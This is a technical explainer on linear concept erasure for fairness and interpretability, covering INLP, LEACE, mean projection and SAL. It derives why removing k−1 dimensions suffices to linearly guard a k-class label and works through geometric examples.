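# How many dimensions must be removed to erase a concept linearly

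## What it means to erase a concept from a representation

Linear concept erasure aims to remove a chosen concept from the vectors that a neural network computes internally, so that no linear classifier can predict the concept from the edited vectors. A linear classifier bases its predictions only on weighted sums of the numbers in a vector. The concept might be the gender of the person a text describes, or the part of speech of a word. Erasure deletes dimensions, which can also remove unrelated information, so the number deleted matters. For a concept with k classes, deleting k−1 dimensions is enough in a precise sense, yet some well-known methods delete dozens or hundreds.

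### Representations, labels and probes

A neural network transforms its input layer by layer. The input's representation at a given layer is a vector X of d numbers, or a point in d-dimensional space. The simplest representations are word embeddings, which assign one fixed vector to each word in a vocabulary, often with d = 300. Many erasure experiments use BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. In BERT, a word's vector also depends on the sentence around it, and the base version has d = 768.

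The concept label Z records which of k classes an input belongs to. Researchers usually write it as a one-hot vector, which has k entries, with a 1 in the position for the input's class and zeros elsewhere. Gender has two classes in most of the datasets, while part-of-speech tag sets range from 12 coarse tags to 45 fine ones.

A linear predictor turns a representation x into k scores, one per class, by computing b + Wx, where W is a k-by-d matrix of weights and b is a list of k constants. A probe is a classifier that researchers train on representations to test whether it can predict the concept label from them, and often it can. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained a linear probe on BERT's vectors, and it identified a word's coarse part of speech correctly 92.3% of the time, compared with 31.8% for always guessing the most common tag.

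### Fairness, and testing what a model relies on

People who build a hiring or lending system may not want its decisions to depend on an applicant's race or gender. With such systems in mind, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP) in *Null It Out*, which repeatedly trains a probe to predict the attribute and deletes the directions the probe uses. They reasoned that the final classifier cannot condition on the attribute if it receives only vectors from which the attribute has been removed.

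Karvonen and Marks (2025) applied the same idea to large language models in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They asked models to screen job candidates and found that realistic details, such as a company's name and a description of its culture, produced differences of up to 12% in interview rates between racial or gender groups. Instructions in the prompt to avoid bias did not prevent this. In open models, they then computed one direction for race and one for gender, each from the difference between the average vectors of two groups, and neutralised both while the model ran. The remaining bias was typically under 1% and always below 2.5%.

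Erasure can also test whether a model uses the information in its representations. A successful probe shows only that the information is present. Elazar and colleagues introduced a method called amnesic probing, in which they erased a property from BERT's vectors, ran the rest of the network on the edited vectors, and measured how well it still predicted words. Erasing coarse part of speech cut word-prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%. Erasing the information about where phrases begin left accuracy at about 94%, although a probe had predicted phrase beginnings with 85% accuracy. This suggests that BERT encodes where phrases begin at the edited layer, but there is no sign that it uses this information there to predict words.

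Any damage to a representation may hurt the network, so Elazar and colleagues added two controls. They deleted the same number of random directions, and they gave the correct labels back to the edited model to see whether its performance recovered. To erase syntactic dependency labels (the grammatical relation each word bears to another), INLP deleted 738 of BERT's 768 directions. Accuracy fell to 7.1%, but deleting 738 random directions lowered it to 12.3%, so most of the drop can be explained by the number of directions deleted.

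According to a recent survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), amnesic probing assumes that a property can be decoded from a representation and that some procedure can remove it without disturbing other information. *What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) applies a form of the method outside language, to models trained on brain recordings, with the same aim of separating what a model encodes from what it uses.

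### The geometry on a sheet of paper

Suppose d = 2, so each representation is a point in the plane, and the concept has two classes of equal size. The class centroids, which are the average positions of the points in each class, are at (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The points of each class form a long thin cloud that leans to the right, like a forward slash. A linear classifier can separate many of the points by class with a straight line between the clouds.

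The edits considered here have the form x → Px + b, where P is a d-by-d matrix and b is a constant vector. For example, the P that sends (x₁, x₂) to (0, x₂) maps the whole plane onto the vertical axis and both centroids to the same point. The null space of a matrix is the set of vectors it sends to zero, which for this P is the horizontal axis. The rank of a matrix is the number of dimensions its outputs fill, which for this P is one. This P is also a projection, because applying it a second time changes nothing.

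The projection in this example is orthogonal because it moves every point horizontally onto a vertical line, perpendicular to the direction of movement. The matrix that sends (x₁, x₂) to (x₂/2, x₂) has the same null space and also brings the two centroids together, but it is an oblique projection because it moves the points horizontally onto a line that leans to the right. When the clouds lean along that line, the oblique projection moves the points less, on average, than the orthogonal one does.

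The constant b sets the value of the deleted coordinate. It doesn't affect what a linear classifier can recover, but it can affect the network considerably. In preliminary tests, Karvonen and Marks found that setting the coordinates along the race and gender directions to zero left some models, including Gemma-3, unable to produce valid answers. They instead set each coordinate to the midpoint between the two group averages.

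Covariance measures how two quantities vary together: it is the average product of their deviations from their means, positive when they tend to rise together and zero when they show no linear relation. The covariance matrix Σ_XX holds this number for every pair of coordinates of X. The cross-covariance matrix Σ_XZ, with d rows and k columns, holds it for every coordinate of X paired with every entry of the label Z. Since the label is one-hot, column j of this matrix has a simple form:

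P(Z = j) · (E[X | Z = j] − E[X])

This is class j's centroid minus the overall mean, multiplied by the share of inputs in that class. On the sheet of paper, the overall mean is (0, 0) and each class holds half the points, so the columns are (½, 0) and (−½, 0). Both lie along the horizontal axis, so the rank of the matrix, called the cross-covariance rank, is one.

Whitening is a linear change of coordinates that gives the data equal variance in every direction, with no correlation between coordinates. Because whitening changes lengths and angles, a projection that is orthogonal in the whitened coordinates is generally not orthogonal in the original ones. Least-squares concept erasure, the method Belrose and colleagues (2023) introduced in *LEACE*, whitens the data, projects them orthogonally, and then undoes the whitening.

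### What "rank 1" refers to

Papers on erasure use "rank" to mean either the number of dimensions a projection deletes or the number it keeps. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, 2022) uses "rank-1 projection" for an edit that deletes one dimension. In linear algebra, a rank-1 projection keeps only one dimension, and a projection that deletes one dimension out of 300 has rank 299. The same paper describes a projection that deletes k dimensions out of D as having "rank at most k" in one passage and rank D−k in another.

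Later papers still differ on whether "rank" counts the dimensions removed or the dimensions kept. In *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026), the "rank-1 linear subspace" is what LEACE removes. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) uses the matrix convention, so its rank-r projection keeps r dimensions and removes the other d−r. A reader who applies the second paper's convention to the first can easily mistake the removal of one dimension for the removal of d−1.

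The term "removed rank" avoids the problem. For an edit x → Px + b, the removed rank is the rank of I − P, where I is the identity matrix. For a projection, this equals the number of dimensions deleted, so both projections on the sheet of paper have a removed rank of one. Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension*, call the same quantity "edit rank" and caution that it can be high for an edit that is not a projection, even when no information is lost. For example, halving every coordinate gives I − P full rank, but doubling the coordinates recovers the original vector.

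### Two definitions of linear guardedness

Researchers say that an edit "guards" a concept when a given kind of predictor can no longer recover it, and they have defined this precisely in more than one way. Ravfogel and colleagues defined guardedness in 2020 through accuracy. A set of vectors is linearly guarded for a label if no linear classifier predicts the label better than always guessing the majority class. In a collection of biographies that researchers often use for gender erasure, the larger group makes up 53.5% of the data, so gender is guarded if no linear classifier exceeds that accuracy. In practice, researchers test this by training probes. Elazar and colleagues ran INLP until the latest probe scored within one percentage point of the majority rate on held-out data.

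Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, measured information instead of counting mistakes. They compared the uncertainty about the label before and after a predictor from a chosen family has access to the representation. They measured this uncertainty with cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the predictor gives less probability to the right answer. The concept is guarded if the best predictor in the family reduces the uncertainty by less than a small amount ε.

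Belrose and colleagues then widened the condition to a whole class of penalties. A loss function is convex if the penalty at the average of two predictions is never more than the average of their two penalties. Cross-entropy and squared error are both convex. X linearly guards Z, on this definition, if for every non-negative loss L that is convex in the prediction,

inf over W and b of E[L(b + WX, Z)] = inf over b of E[L(b, Z)].

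The left side is the lowest expected loss that any linear predictor can achieve, and the right side is the lowest that a predictor can achieve if it gives the same answer for every X. Belrose and colleagues proved that this condition holds exactly when all the class centroids coincide, or equivalently when every entry of Σ_XZ is zero.

Neither the 2020 definition nor the 2023 definition implies the other. Accuracy is not a convex loss, because it jumps when a score crosses the boundary between classes and stays flat everywhere else. Below, "linear guardedness" without further qualification refers to the 2023 condition. Jin and colleagues also warn against treating the failure of one trained probe as proof of erasure. A particular logistic regression may fail because of its training objective or the sample, so its failure is much weaker evidence than a statement about every linear predictor.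 Even that statement is weaker than full statistical independence between the edited vectors and the label.

### From ten word pairs to hundreds of directions

The question of how many dimensions to remove goes back to word embeddings. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) studied a 300-dimensional embedding trained on Google News and found that its geometry reproduced gender stereotypes, including the analogy in their title. To locate gender in the embedding, they picked ten word pairs by hand, such as she and he, woman and man, and Mary and John, and subtracted one vector in each pair from the other. The ten differences were not parallel, but principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, showed that one direction accounted for most of their variance. Ten random vectors had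 no such dominant direction.

Bolukbasi and colleagues took this leading component, scaled to length one, as the gender direction g. They subtracted the component along g, (v·g)g, from the vector v of each word that ought to be neutral, such as "nurse", and rescaled the result. They wrote their algorithm to allow for a gender subspace with more dimensions. They credited Benjamin Schmidt with independently proposing to delete one dimension for every gender pair. In both cases the number of dimensions came from a choice of word pairs, without a test of whether a classifier could still recover gender afterwards.

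Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, examined two debiasing methods and showed that gender could still be recovered from the distances between supposedly neutralised words. Ravfogel and colleagues responded with INLP, which learns the directions to delete from labelled data. On another set of word vectors, they compared deleting ten learned directions with deleting the ten hand-picked ones. A linear classifier then identified a word's gender bias with 54.4% accuracy after the learned deletions and 80.7% after the hand-picked ones. They also ran 35 rounds of INLP on the word vectors and used 300 classifiers on BERT's representations of biographies, and they concluded that the gender subspace "is actually spanned by dozens to hundreds of orthogonal directions".

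Two years later, Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues reduced gender prediction from the same word vectors almost to chance by deleting a single dimension. INLP had not reached that level after deleting twenty. The researchers had labeled the words by their position along the line from "he" to "she", so the labels came from one direction. Many other directions can predict such a label to some degree because they correlate with that line, but an edit does not necessarily have to delete them all.

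## Why k−1 dimensions are enough, and when fewer are

Linear guardedness is equivalent to equal class centroids, and this equivalence determines how many dimensions an edit must remove. Below, p_j > 0 is the share of inputs in class j, μ_j is the centroid of that class, and μ is the mean of all inputs.

### Equal centroids imply guardedness

The proof uses Jensen's inequality: the average of a convex function over several values is never less than the function at their average. Suppose a predictor gives two members of a class the scores 0.2 and 0.8, when the correct score for both is 1. The squared errors are 0.64 and 0.04, which average 0.34. Giving both members the average score, 0.5, would lower the average squared error to 0.25. With a convex loss, variation in scores within a class can therefore raise the average loss but never reduce it.

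Now take any linear predictor b + Wx and any convex loss L. Within class j, Jensen's inequality gives

E[L(b + WX, j) | Z = j] ≥ L(b + Wμ_j, j).

The right side contains the centroid because the predictor is linear, so the average score in a class equals the score of the average point. If every centroid equals μ, the right side becomes L(b + Wμ, j), and the scores b + Wμ are the same for every class. Averaging over the classes gives

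E[L(b + WX, Z)] ≥ E[L(b + Wμ, Z)].

The constant predictor b + Wμ therefore does at least as well as the original predictor. This holds for every W and b, so no linear predictor beats the best constant one.

This is Theorem 3.1 of *LEACE*. Its only assumption about the shape of the data is that the means are finite, so the classes may differ in spread or form several separate clumps. The theorem does not cover accuracy, because a threshold can sometimes separate classes with equal means.

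### Guardedness implies equal centroids

For the converse, we only need to consider cross-entropy. A predictor trained with this loss turns its k scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by their sum. The best constant predictor gives each class a probability equal to its share p_j.

Could a small change to the weights improve on this? The derivative of cross-entropy with respect to the score for class j is the predicted probability of class j, minus 1 if class j is the correct answer. At the best constant predictor, the derivative of the expected loss with respect to the weights for class j is therefore

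E[(p_j − Z_j)X] = p_j μ − p_j μ_j = −p_j(μ_j − μ),

where Z_j is entry j of the one-hot label. If this derivative were not zero, a small step in the opposite direction would lower the loss. When no linear predictor can beat the constant one, the derivative must be zero for every class. Since p_j is positive, every μ_j must equal μ.

Belrose and colleagues prove the same implication for a wider family of losses, with conditions on how the loss changes with the score of a wrong class. Some condition beyond convexity is necessary, because a loss that always equals zero is convex, and under it no predictor improves on a constant one, wherever the centroids are.

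The derivative above is also column j of the cross-covariance matrix Σ_XZ with its sign reversed. The matrix therefore shows how logistic regression, a linear predictor trained with cross-entropy, could begin to improve on predicting the class shares. If the matrix is zero, no linear predictor can beat a constant prediction under cross-entropy or any other convex loss. These statements concern exact averages over the whole population of inputs, not a probe trained on a sample.

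### From equal centroids to a condition on the edit

Linear guardedness, equal centroids and Σ_XZ = 0 are therefore equivalent. *LEACE* adds a fourth equivalent condition from fairness research, which is that every linear predictor must satisfy statistical parity. This means that its average output is the same in every class. The average output of a linear predictor in class j is b + Wμ_j, so if the centroids are equal, every linear predictor satisfies parity. Conversely, the identity map is a linear predictor whose average outputs are the centroids, so if every linear predictor satisfies parity, the centroids are equal.

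Kleindessner, Russell and colleagues (2023) also arrived at equal means in *Efficient fair PCA for fair representation learning*. They modified principal component analysis to keep the reduced data from revealing a person's demographic group. Because a linear projection cannot always remove all information about the group, they required only that every linear function of the reduced data be uncorrelated with group membership, and showed that this makes the group means equal. Belrose and colleagues later noted that this method achieves linear guardedness, as do mean projection and SAL (spectral attribute removal) with suitable settings.

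Now consider an edit x → Px + b. Adding a constant does not change a covariance, and multiplying X by P multiplies the covariance by P:

Cov(PX + b, Z) = PΣ_XZ.

The edited representation therefore guards Z exactly when PΣ_XZ = 0 (Theorem 4.1 of *LEACE*). This means that the null space of P must contain every direction from the overall mean to a class centroid. The condition does not restrict what P does outside the span of these directions, and the LEACE formula gives the P that satisfies the condition while changing the representation as little as possible.

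### The upper bound

The entries of a one-hot label always add up to 1, and a constant has zero covariance with everything. The columns of the cross-covariance matrix therefore add up to zero:

Cov(X, Z₁ + … + Z_k) = Cov(X, 1) = 0.

Any one column is minus the sum of the others, so at most k−1 columns are independent. The matrix also has only d rows, which limits its rank to d. Together,

rank(Σ_XZ) ≤ min(d, k−1).

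Let r be the rank of Σ_XZ. The columns of Σ_XZ span a space of r dimensions, and the orthogonal projection P that deletes this space satisfies PΣ_XZ = 0. Deleting these r dimensions is therefore enough for linear guardedness, and r is at most k−1.

The k−1 bound is a corollary of Theorem 4.1 in Belrose and colleagues' paper, though they do not state it as a separate theorem. When they erased 18 part-of-speech tags from BERT's representations, LEACE lowered the rank by 17, which matches the bound. Twenty rounds of INLP lowered it by 360, and a classifier could still predict the tags more accurately than by always guessing the most common one.

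The same count appeared slightly earlier in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* by Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), the paper that introduced mean projection. They wrote that n classes need n−1 projections. In one experiment, they used three groups of 7,500 words each (feminine, masculine and neutral) and projected out two directions, from the feminine mean to the neutral mean and from the masculine mean to the neutral mean. A linear classifier's accuracy was then 34.1%, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing, compared with 34.9% after INLP.

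Kleindessner and colleagues give an equivalent limit for fair PCA. With m groups, the method can keep at most d−m+1 dimensions, so it must remove at least m−1.

When a label has more classes than the representation has dimensions, erasing it can require removing all d dimensions. For example, erasing a label with 1,000 classes could require removing all 768 dimensions of BERT-base's representation, which would leave the same vector for every input.

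### The lower bound

Suppose an affine edit guards the label, so PΣ_XZ = 0. Subtracting this from Σ_XZ gives

(I − P)Σ_XZ = Σ_XZ.

The rank of a product of matrices never exceeds the rank of either factor, so the removed rank, which is the rank of I − P, must be at least the rank of Σ_XZ. This holds for every affine edit that guards the label, including edits that are not projections. Since deleting r dimensions is also enough, the cross-covariance rank is the smallest possible removed rank. Jin and colleagues use the same step to find the minimum when the representation and label are jointly Gaussian.

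If a projection erases the concept by deleting only r dimensions, its null space must equal the column space of Σ_XZ, because it has to contain that column space and both have r dimensions. With two classes, the columns are p₁p₂δ and −p₁p₂δ, where δ is the difference between the centroids. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), which studies how language models represent true and false statements, concludes that in this case any projection that erases the label by deleting one dimension must delete the direction δ.

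The lower bound holds when the edit applies the same affine map to every input. With each input's label, one could instead shift every member of class j by μ − μ_j. This moves all the centroids to μ without changing the shape of any class, so it need not delete any dimension. Belrose and colleagues call this method Oracle LEACE and prove that it makes the smallest mean squared change of any edit that leaves zero covariance with the label. It needs the label of every input it edits, whereas ordinary LEACE needs labels only for the data used to fit the edit.

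### Three classes in a plane or on a line

The rank of the cross-covariance Σ_XZ is the dimension of the smallest flat that contains all the centroids. A flat is a point, line, plane or higher-dimensional equivalent that need not pass through the origin. The overall mean μ is a weighted average of the centroids μ_j, so it lies in this flat, and the vectors μ_j − μ span the directions within it.

Take three equally likely classes in a three-dimensional representation, with centroids at

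(2, 0, 0), (0, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 0).

The overall mean is (2/3, 2/3, 0). Subtracting it from each centroid and multiplying by 1/3 gives the columns of Σ_XZ:

(4/9, −2/9, 0), (−2/9, 4/9, 0) and (−2/9, −2/9, 0).

They must add up to zero, but no two are parallel, so the rank is two. The centroids form a triangle, and an edit has to remove both dimensions of its plane. Setting the first two coordinates to zero does this and leaves the third unchanged.

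Now move the third centroid so that the three are at

(2, 0, 0), (0, 2, 0) and (1, 1, 0).

The overall mean is (1, 1, 0), and the columns of Σ_XZ are

(1/3, −1/3, 0), (−1/3, 1/3, 0) and (0, 0, 0).

The rank is one, because the third centroid lies on the line between the other two. Replacing the first two coordinates of every point with their average sends all three centroids to (1, 1, 0). This removes only one direction, (1, −1, 0), although k−1 is two. Classes that represent degrees of one quality, such as small, medium and large, might have centroids on a line, but they don't have to. Centroids estimated from a finite sample will rarely line up exactly, even if the true ones do.

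The relative sizes of the classes do not affect how many dimensions must be removed. If one class becomes more common while the centroids stay fixed, the overall mean moves within the same flat. This changes the entries of Σ_XZ but not its column space. Collecting more examples of a rare class may therefore improve the estimate of its centroid, but it doesn't change which directions an edit should remove.

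With three or more classes, deleting the centroid differences one after another can fail. In the triangle example, the vector from the first centroid to the second is (−2, 2, 0), and the vector from the first to the third is (−2, 0, 0). Orthogonally projecting out (−2, 2, 0) moves the first two centroids to (1, 1, 0) and leaves the third at the origin. Projecting out the original vector (−2, 0, 0) next sets the first coordinate to zero, which moves the first two centroids to (0, 1, 0), still one unit from the third. The second deletion should instead use the difference that remains after the first, (1, 1, 0). Deleting the plane spanned by the two original vectors is equivalent.

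### Several labels at once

When there are two attributes to erase, such as gender and age group, each has its own cross-covariance matrix. An edit guards both attributes separately when P maps the columns of both matrices to zero. If each attribute has two classes, each matrix has rank at most one, so deleting two dimensions is enough.

Guarding the combination is a stronger requirement. Two binary attributes define four classes, such as younger women, older women, younger men and older men, and a label with four classes can require the deletion of three dimensions. To see the difference, write one attribute as a = 1 or −1 and the other as b = 1 or −1. Suppose the four combinations are equally common and each has its centroid at (a, b, ab). The four centroids are

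(1, 1, 1), (1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1).

Inputs with a = 1 have an average of (1, 0, 0), and those with a = −1 have an average of (−1, 0, 0). For b, the averages are (0, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 0). Deleting the first two coordinates therefore guards each attribute separately. The third coordinate still averages 1 when a and b agree and −1 when they differ. In the example of gender and age, a linear predictor could use it to distinguish younger women and older men from older women and younger men. Guarding the four-way label requires deleting the third coordinate too.

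The third dimension is unnecessary if the centroid moves by the same vector from younger to older people among women as among men. The four centroids then form a parallelogram or lie on a line, so they span at most two dimensions. As long as all four combinations occur, an edit that guards the two attributes separately also guards their combination. The third dimension matters only when the effect of one attribute on the representation depends on the other.

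The gap between guarding attributes separately and guarding their combination grows quickly with the number of attributes. Kleindessner and colleagues guard attributes separately by placing their label matrices side by side. If attribute r has m_r groups, their method has to remove at most the sum of m_r − 1 dimensions over the attributes. The full combination can have as many classes as the product of the m_r, so erasing it can require removing that product minus one. For ten binary attributes, the limits are 10 dimensions for separate guarding and 1,023 for the combination, which is more than the 768 dimensions of BERT base.

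Another variation is equality of opportunity, which requires a prediction to be unrelated to group membership only among people whose true outcome is positive, such as borrowers who would repay a loan. Kleindessner and colleagues adapt fair PCA to this goal by fitting it only to those people. For m groups, the method still removes at most m−1 directions, but it computes them from the groups' centroids within that subset, so the centroids of the full groups may still differ after the edit.

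### Continuous labels

Some concepts are quantities, such as a person's age or the angle of an object. Let Z be a list of q unrestricted numbers. Belrose and colleagues extend their result to this case for squared error, the loss that ordinary linear regression minimises. The best constant predictor is the mean of Z. At that predictor, the derivative of the expected squared error with respect to the weights W is −2 times the transpose of Σ_XZ. Because squared error is convex, the mean is optimal among linear predictors if and only if Σ_XZ = 0.

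When Z is a vector of q numbers instead of a one-hot label, an edit P must still satisfy PΣ_XZ = 0, and the smallest removed rank is still the rank of Σ_XZ. The upper limit on that rank is now min(d, q), because the entries of Z need not add up to a constant. Erasing a single number such as age therefore requires removing at most one dimension. Jin and colleagues describe an angle by its sine and cosine, and in their constructed example, removing two dimensions guards it.

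The count therefore depends on how the researcher codes the concept. Erasing age coded as a number requires removing at most one dimension, but erasing age coded in ten bands can require removing nine. The guarantees also differ. Suppose Z takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often, and the representation is the single number X = Z². The covariance of X and Z is zero, so no linear predictor of the number Z improves on a constant under squared error. If the three values are treated as classes, their centroids are 1, 0 and 1. Because these are not all equal, the representation does not guard the class label.

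Zero covariance with a one-hot label forces every class to have the same mean, while zero covariance with a numerical label only requires the differences in mean to cancel across its values, as they do here for −1 and 1. The proof from Jensen's inequality needs equal means at every value of the label, so it fails for a numerical label. In the same example, the loss (η − Z²)² is convex in the prediction η, and the linear predictor η = X reduces it to zero, which no constant predictor can do.

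If Z has as many dimensions as the representation, exact erasure can remove all the information in the representation. When Σ_XZ is square and invertible, PΣ_XZ = 0 implies P = 0, so the edit sends every input to the same vector b.

Tello Ayala, Perlis and colleagues (2026) give an example of this in *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views*. They wanted to find out what a medical model learns from raw data, such as a full health record, beyond the features that experts select. One approach is to erase the expert features from the model's representation and examine what is left. In their example, the representation has four independent factors. The expert features contain the first factor exactly, a noisy copy of the second with a correlation of 0.7, and noisy copies of the other two with correlations of 0.3.

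With the scales they chose, the cross-covariance matrix is diagonal, with entries 2, 0.7, 0.003 and 0.006. None of these is zero, so the matrix is invertible and exact linear erasure deletes all four factors. It removes the last two completely, even though the expert features account for only 9% of the variance in each. Every direction with a nonzero association with the label adds one to the rank, however weak the association.

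Two alternatives keep more information. The first uses linear regression to predict the representation from the expert features, then subtracts the prediction, leaving a residual that has zero covariance with those features. From this residual, a linear predictor can still recover 51% of the variance in the second factor and 91% in each of the last two. This subtraction is the continuous form of Oracle LEACE, and it can keep this information because it uses each input's expert features during editing. Tello Ayala and colleagues propose the second, which deletes only the directions whose correlation with the expert features reaches a chosen threshold. With a threshold between 0.3 and 0.7, it deletes the first two factors and keeps the last two. The result is not linearly guarded, since the last two factors still correlate with the expert features, but the method was not meant to achieve that.

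### The same count in older statistics

Statisticians knew the number k−1 long before anyone tried to erase concepts from neural networks. Linear discriminant analysis, which goes back to work by Ronald Fisher in 1936, looks for directions that separate groups well relative to the variation within each group. Prendergast and Smith (2019), in *Influence functions for Linear Discriminant Analysis*, obtain these directions from a matrix whose rank is at most g−1 for g groups. One of its two factors measures the variation between groups. In the notation used here, that factor is

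B = Σ_j p_j(μ_j − μ)(μ_j − μ)ᵀ,

where Σ_j means a sum over the classes. The columns of B span the same space as the columns of Σ_XZ, so the two matrices have the same rank. The other factor is the inverse of the covariance within groups, which changes the directions but not their number.

Fisher's directions generally differ from the ones an edit must delete. For two groups, a one-dimensional erasing projection must delete the difference between the centroids, whereas Fisher's direction is the inverse covariance matrix times that difference. The two agree only in special cases, such as when the data within each group have equal variance in every direction.

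Sliced inverse regression, which Ker-Chau Li introduced in 1991, leads to the same count, although it addresses a different problem. It is used to find a few combinations of many predictors that are enough to explain a response. The method divides the response values into slices, averages the predictors within each slice, and finds the main directions along which these averages differ. When the response is a class, each class is a slice, as the tutorial *Sufficient Dimension Reduction for High-Dimensional Regression and Low-Dimensional Embedding* (2021) explains, so the slice averages are the class centroids.

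The link with the cross-covariance matrix is especially clear in *High-dimensional Statistical Inference and Variable Selection Using Sufficient Dimension Association* (2024). It uses covariances between the part of each predictor that the other predictors do not explain linearly and slice indicators, which are 1 inside a slice and 0 outside it. For a response with k classes, the slice indicators are the entries of the one-hot label. Prendergast and Smith also point out that sliced inverse regression gives the same directions as Fisher's, apart from their lengths.

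This small number of directions can be a drawback when the goal is to predict a class. In *Sufficient Dimension Reduction for Classification*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018) object that sliced inverse regression can find only one direction when the response is binary, which can make classification less accurate. Their method compares whole distributions instead of averages, so the number of classes no longer limits the number of directions. For erasure, the same limit keeps the number of deleted dimensions small, but differences between classes that do not affect their means can survive.

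## Edits that remove the same number of dimensions can differ

When a projection guards a label by removing as few dimensions as possible, the cross-covariance matrix determines which directions it deletes but not where it sends the points. The projection's range, the set of its possible outputs, can be any subspace of the right dimension that shares only the origin with the deleted directions. For example, the vertical line and the leaning line on the sheet of paper are two possible ranges for the same deleted direction.

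### Whitening, projecting and unwhitening

Among the possible ranges, LEACE uses the one that gives the smallest mean squared change. It has three steps.

The first step whitens the data by multiplying x − μ by W, the inverse of the symmetric square root of Σ_XX. The cross-covariance with the label becomes WΣ_XZ. The second step deletes the column space of WΣ_XZ by orthogonal projection. The third step multiplies by W⁻¹ to return to the original coordinates. If Π is the matrix that projects orthogonally onto the column space of WΣ_XZ, the whole edit is

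r(x) = x − W⁻¹ΠW(x − μ).

The matrix of this edit is P = I − W⁻¹ΠW. Since Π leaves the columns of WΣ_XZ unchanged, PΣ_XZ = Σ_XZ − W⁻¹WΣ_XZ = 0, so the edit guards the label. Its removed rank is the rank of Π, which equals the rank of Σ_XZ. If the data do not vary in some directions, a pseudoinverse replaces the inverse, and the edit does not change the data in those directions.

### Four points in the plane

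Belrose and colleagues give a small example. The coordinate X₁ and the label Z are independent, and each is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The second coordinate is X₂ = X₁ + Z. The four equally likely points are (1, 2) and (−1, 0) with Z = 1, and (1, 0) and (−1, −2) with Z = −1. The class centroids are (0, 1) and (0, −1), so a projection that linearly erases Z by deleting only one dimension must delete the vertical direction.

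The orthogonal projection sets X₂ to zero. It moves (1, 2) and (−1, −2) by a distance of 2 and leaves the other two points where they are, so the mean squared change is (4 + 4)/4 = 2.

LEACE's whitening step sends (x₁, x₂) to (3x₁ − x₂, 2x₂ − x₁)/√5. This turns the parallelogram formed by the four original points into a square with corners at (1, 3)/√5, (3, −1)/√5 and their negatives. The class centroids now differ along the direction (−1, 2). Removing this direction by orthogonal projection sends the corners (1, 3)/√5 and (3, −1)/√5 both to (2, 1)/√5, which unwhitening maps to (1, 1). The other two corners end at (−1, −1).

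The complete edit sends (x₁, x₂) to (x₁, x₁). Every point moves a distance of 1, so the mean squared change is 1, half that of the orthogonal edit. The change is smaller because X₁ carries no information about Z but predicts part of X₂, and LEACE keeps that part.

### Why one edit is best for every inner-product norm

Squared distance weights all directions equally, but a network may be much more sensitive to some directions than to others. An inner-product norm allows for this by measuring the squared length of a change v as vᵀMv, where M is a matrix of weights chosen so that vᵀMv is never negative. Belrose and colleagues proved that LEACE minimises the mean squared change for every such M at once.

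For any direction u, the edit replaces the centred coordinate uᵀ(X − μ) with another linear function of X, which must be uncorrelated with the label Z. Both functions are weighted sums of the whitened coordinates. We can choose the whitened axes so that the first r span the column space of WΣ_XZ, which leaves the coordinates along the remaining axes uncorrelated with Z. Whitened coordinates are uncorrelated with each other and have variance one, so the expected squared error of a replacement is the sum of the squared differences between its weights and the original ones. The first r weights must be zero for the replacement to be uncorrelated with Z. LEACE minimises the error by leaving the other weights unchanged.

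The argument works for every direction u, and the same matrix P gives the best replacement each time. Any inner-product norm adds up squared changes along a set of perpendicular directions, each with its own weight. LEACE minimises every term in the sum, so it minimises the total whatever the weights are.

A quadratic formula of this kind can measure geometric distance, and for a small edit it can also approximate the change in a network's output probabilities. The approximation can fail for large edits. The theorem also uses the same M for every input, although a network's sensitivity can vary between inputs.

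### Mean projection and SAL

Mean projection and full-rank SAL also remove the minimum number of dimensions, but they use orthogonal projections in the original coordinates. For two classes with centroid difference δ, mean projection is

x → x − δ(δᵀx)/(δᵀδ).

With the same two classes, the LEACE formula simplifies to

x → x − δ(δᵀΣ_XX⁻¹(x − μ))/(δᵀΣ_XX⁻¹δ).

Both edits move every point parallel to δ, but by different amounts. In mean projection, the amount depends on the point's position along δ. In LEACE, it depends on the position along Σ_XX⁻¹δ, which is Fisher's discriminant direction up to length, so LEACE accounts for correlations between coordinates. Apart from the constant, the two edits agree when δ is a principal direction of the data, and in particular when the data are white (uncorrelated, with equal variance in all directions). *MidSteer* (2026), a framework for controlling generative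 models, proves a version of this result for centred white data, where deleting a steering direction is the LEACE edit.

SAL, which Shao, Ziser and Cohen (2022), in *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter*, introduced, handles any number of classes. It uses the singular value decomposition of Σ_XZ, which finds perpendicular directions in the representation and ranks them by how strongly they covary with the label. If the columns of U are the leading n directions, the edit is

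x → (I − UUᵀ)x.

Full-rank SAL sets n to the rank of Σ_XZ, so it deletes the whole column space and guarantees linear guardedness. The original method instead uses the first n for which the largest singular value exceeds the (n+1)th by a chosen factor, so it may leave weaker associations in place.

In an experiment on gender in word embeddings, Shao and colleagues found that deleting one direction did not reduce a linear classifier's accuracy, while deleting two reduced it to 50.2%. For a label with two classes, one direction should have been enough. The likely explanation is that the data were not centred. Shao and colleagues average the products of x and z, assuming that both already have mean zero. If they do not, the columns for a one-hot label are p_jμ_j instead of p_j(μ_j − μ), and two classes can give a matrix of rank two. Haghighatkhah and colleagues describe a related method that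 uses class means but projects by way of the origin, and it also needs one more projection than mean projection.

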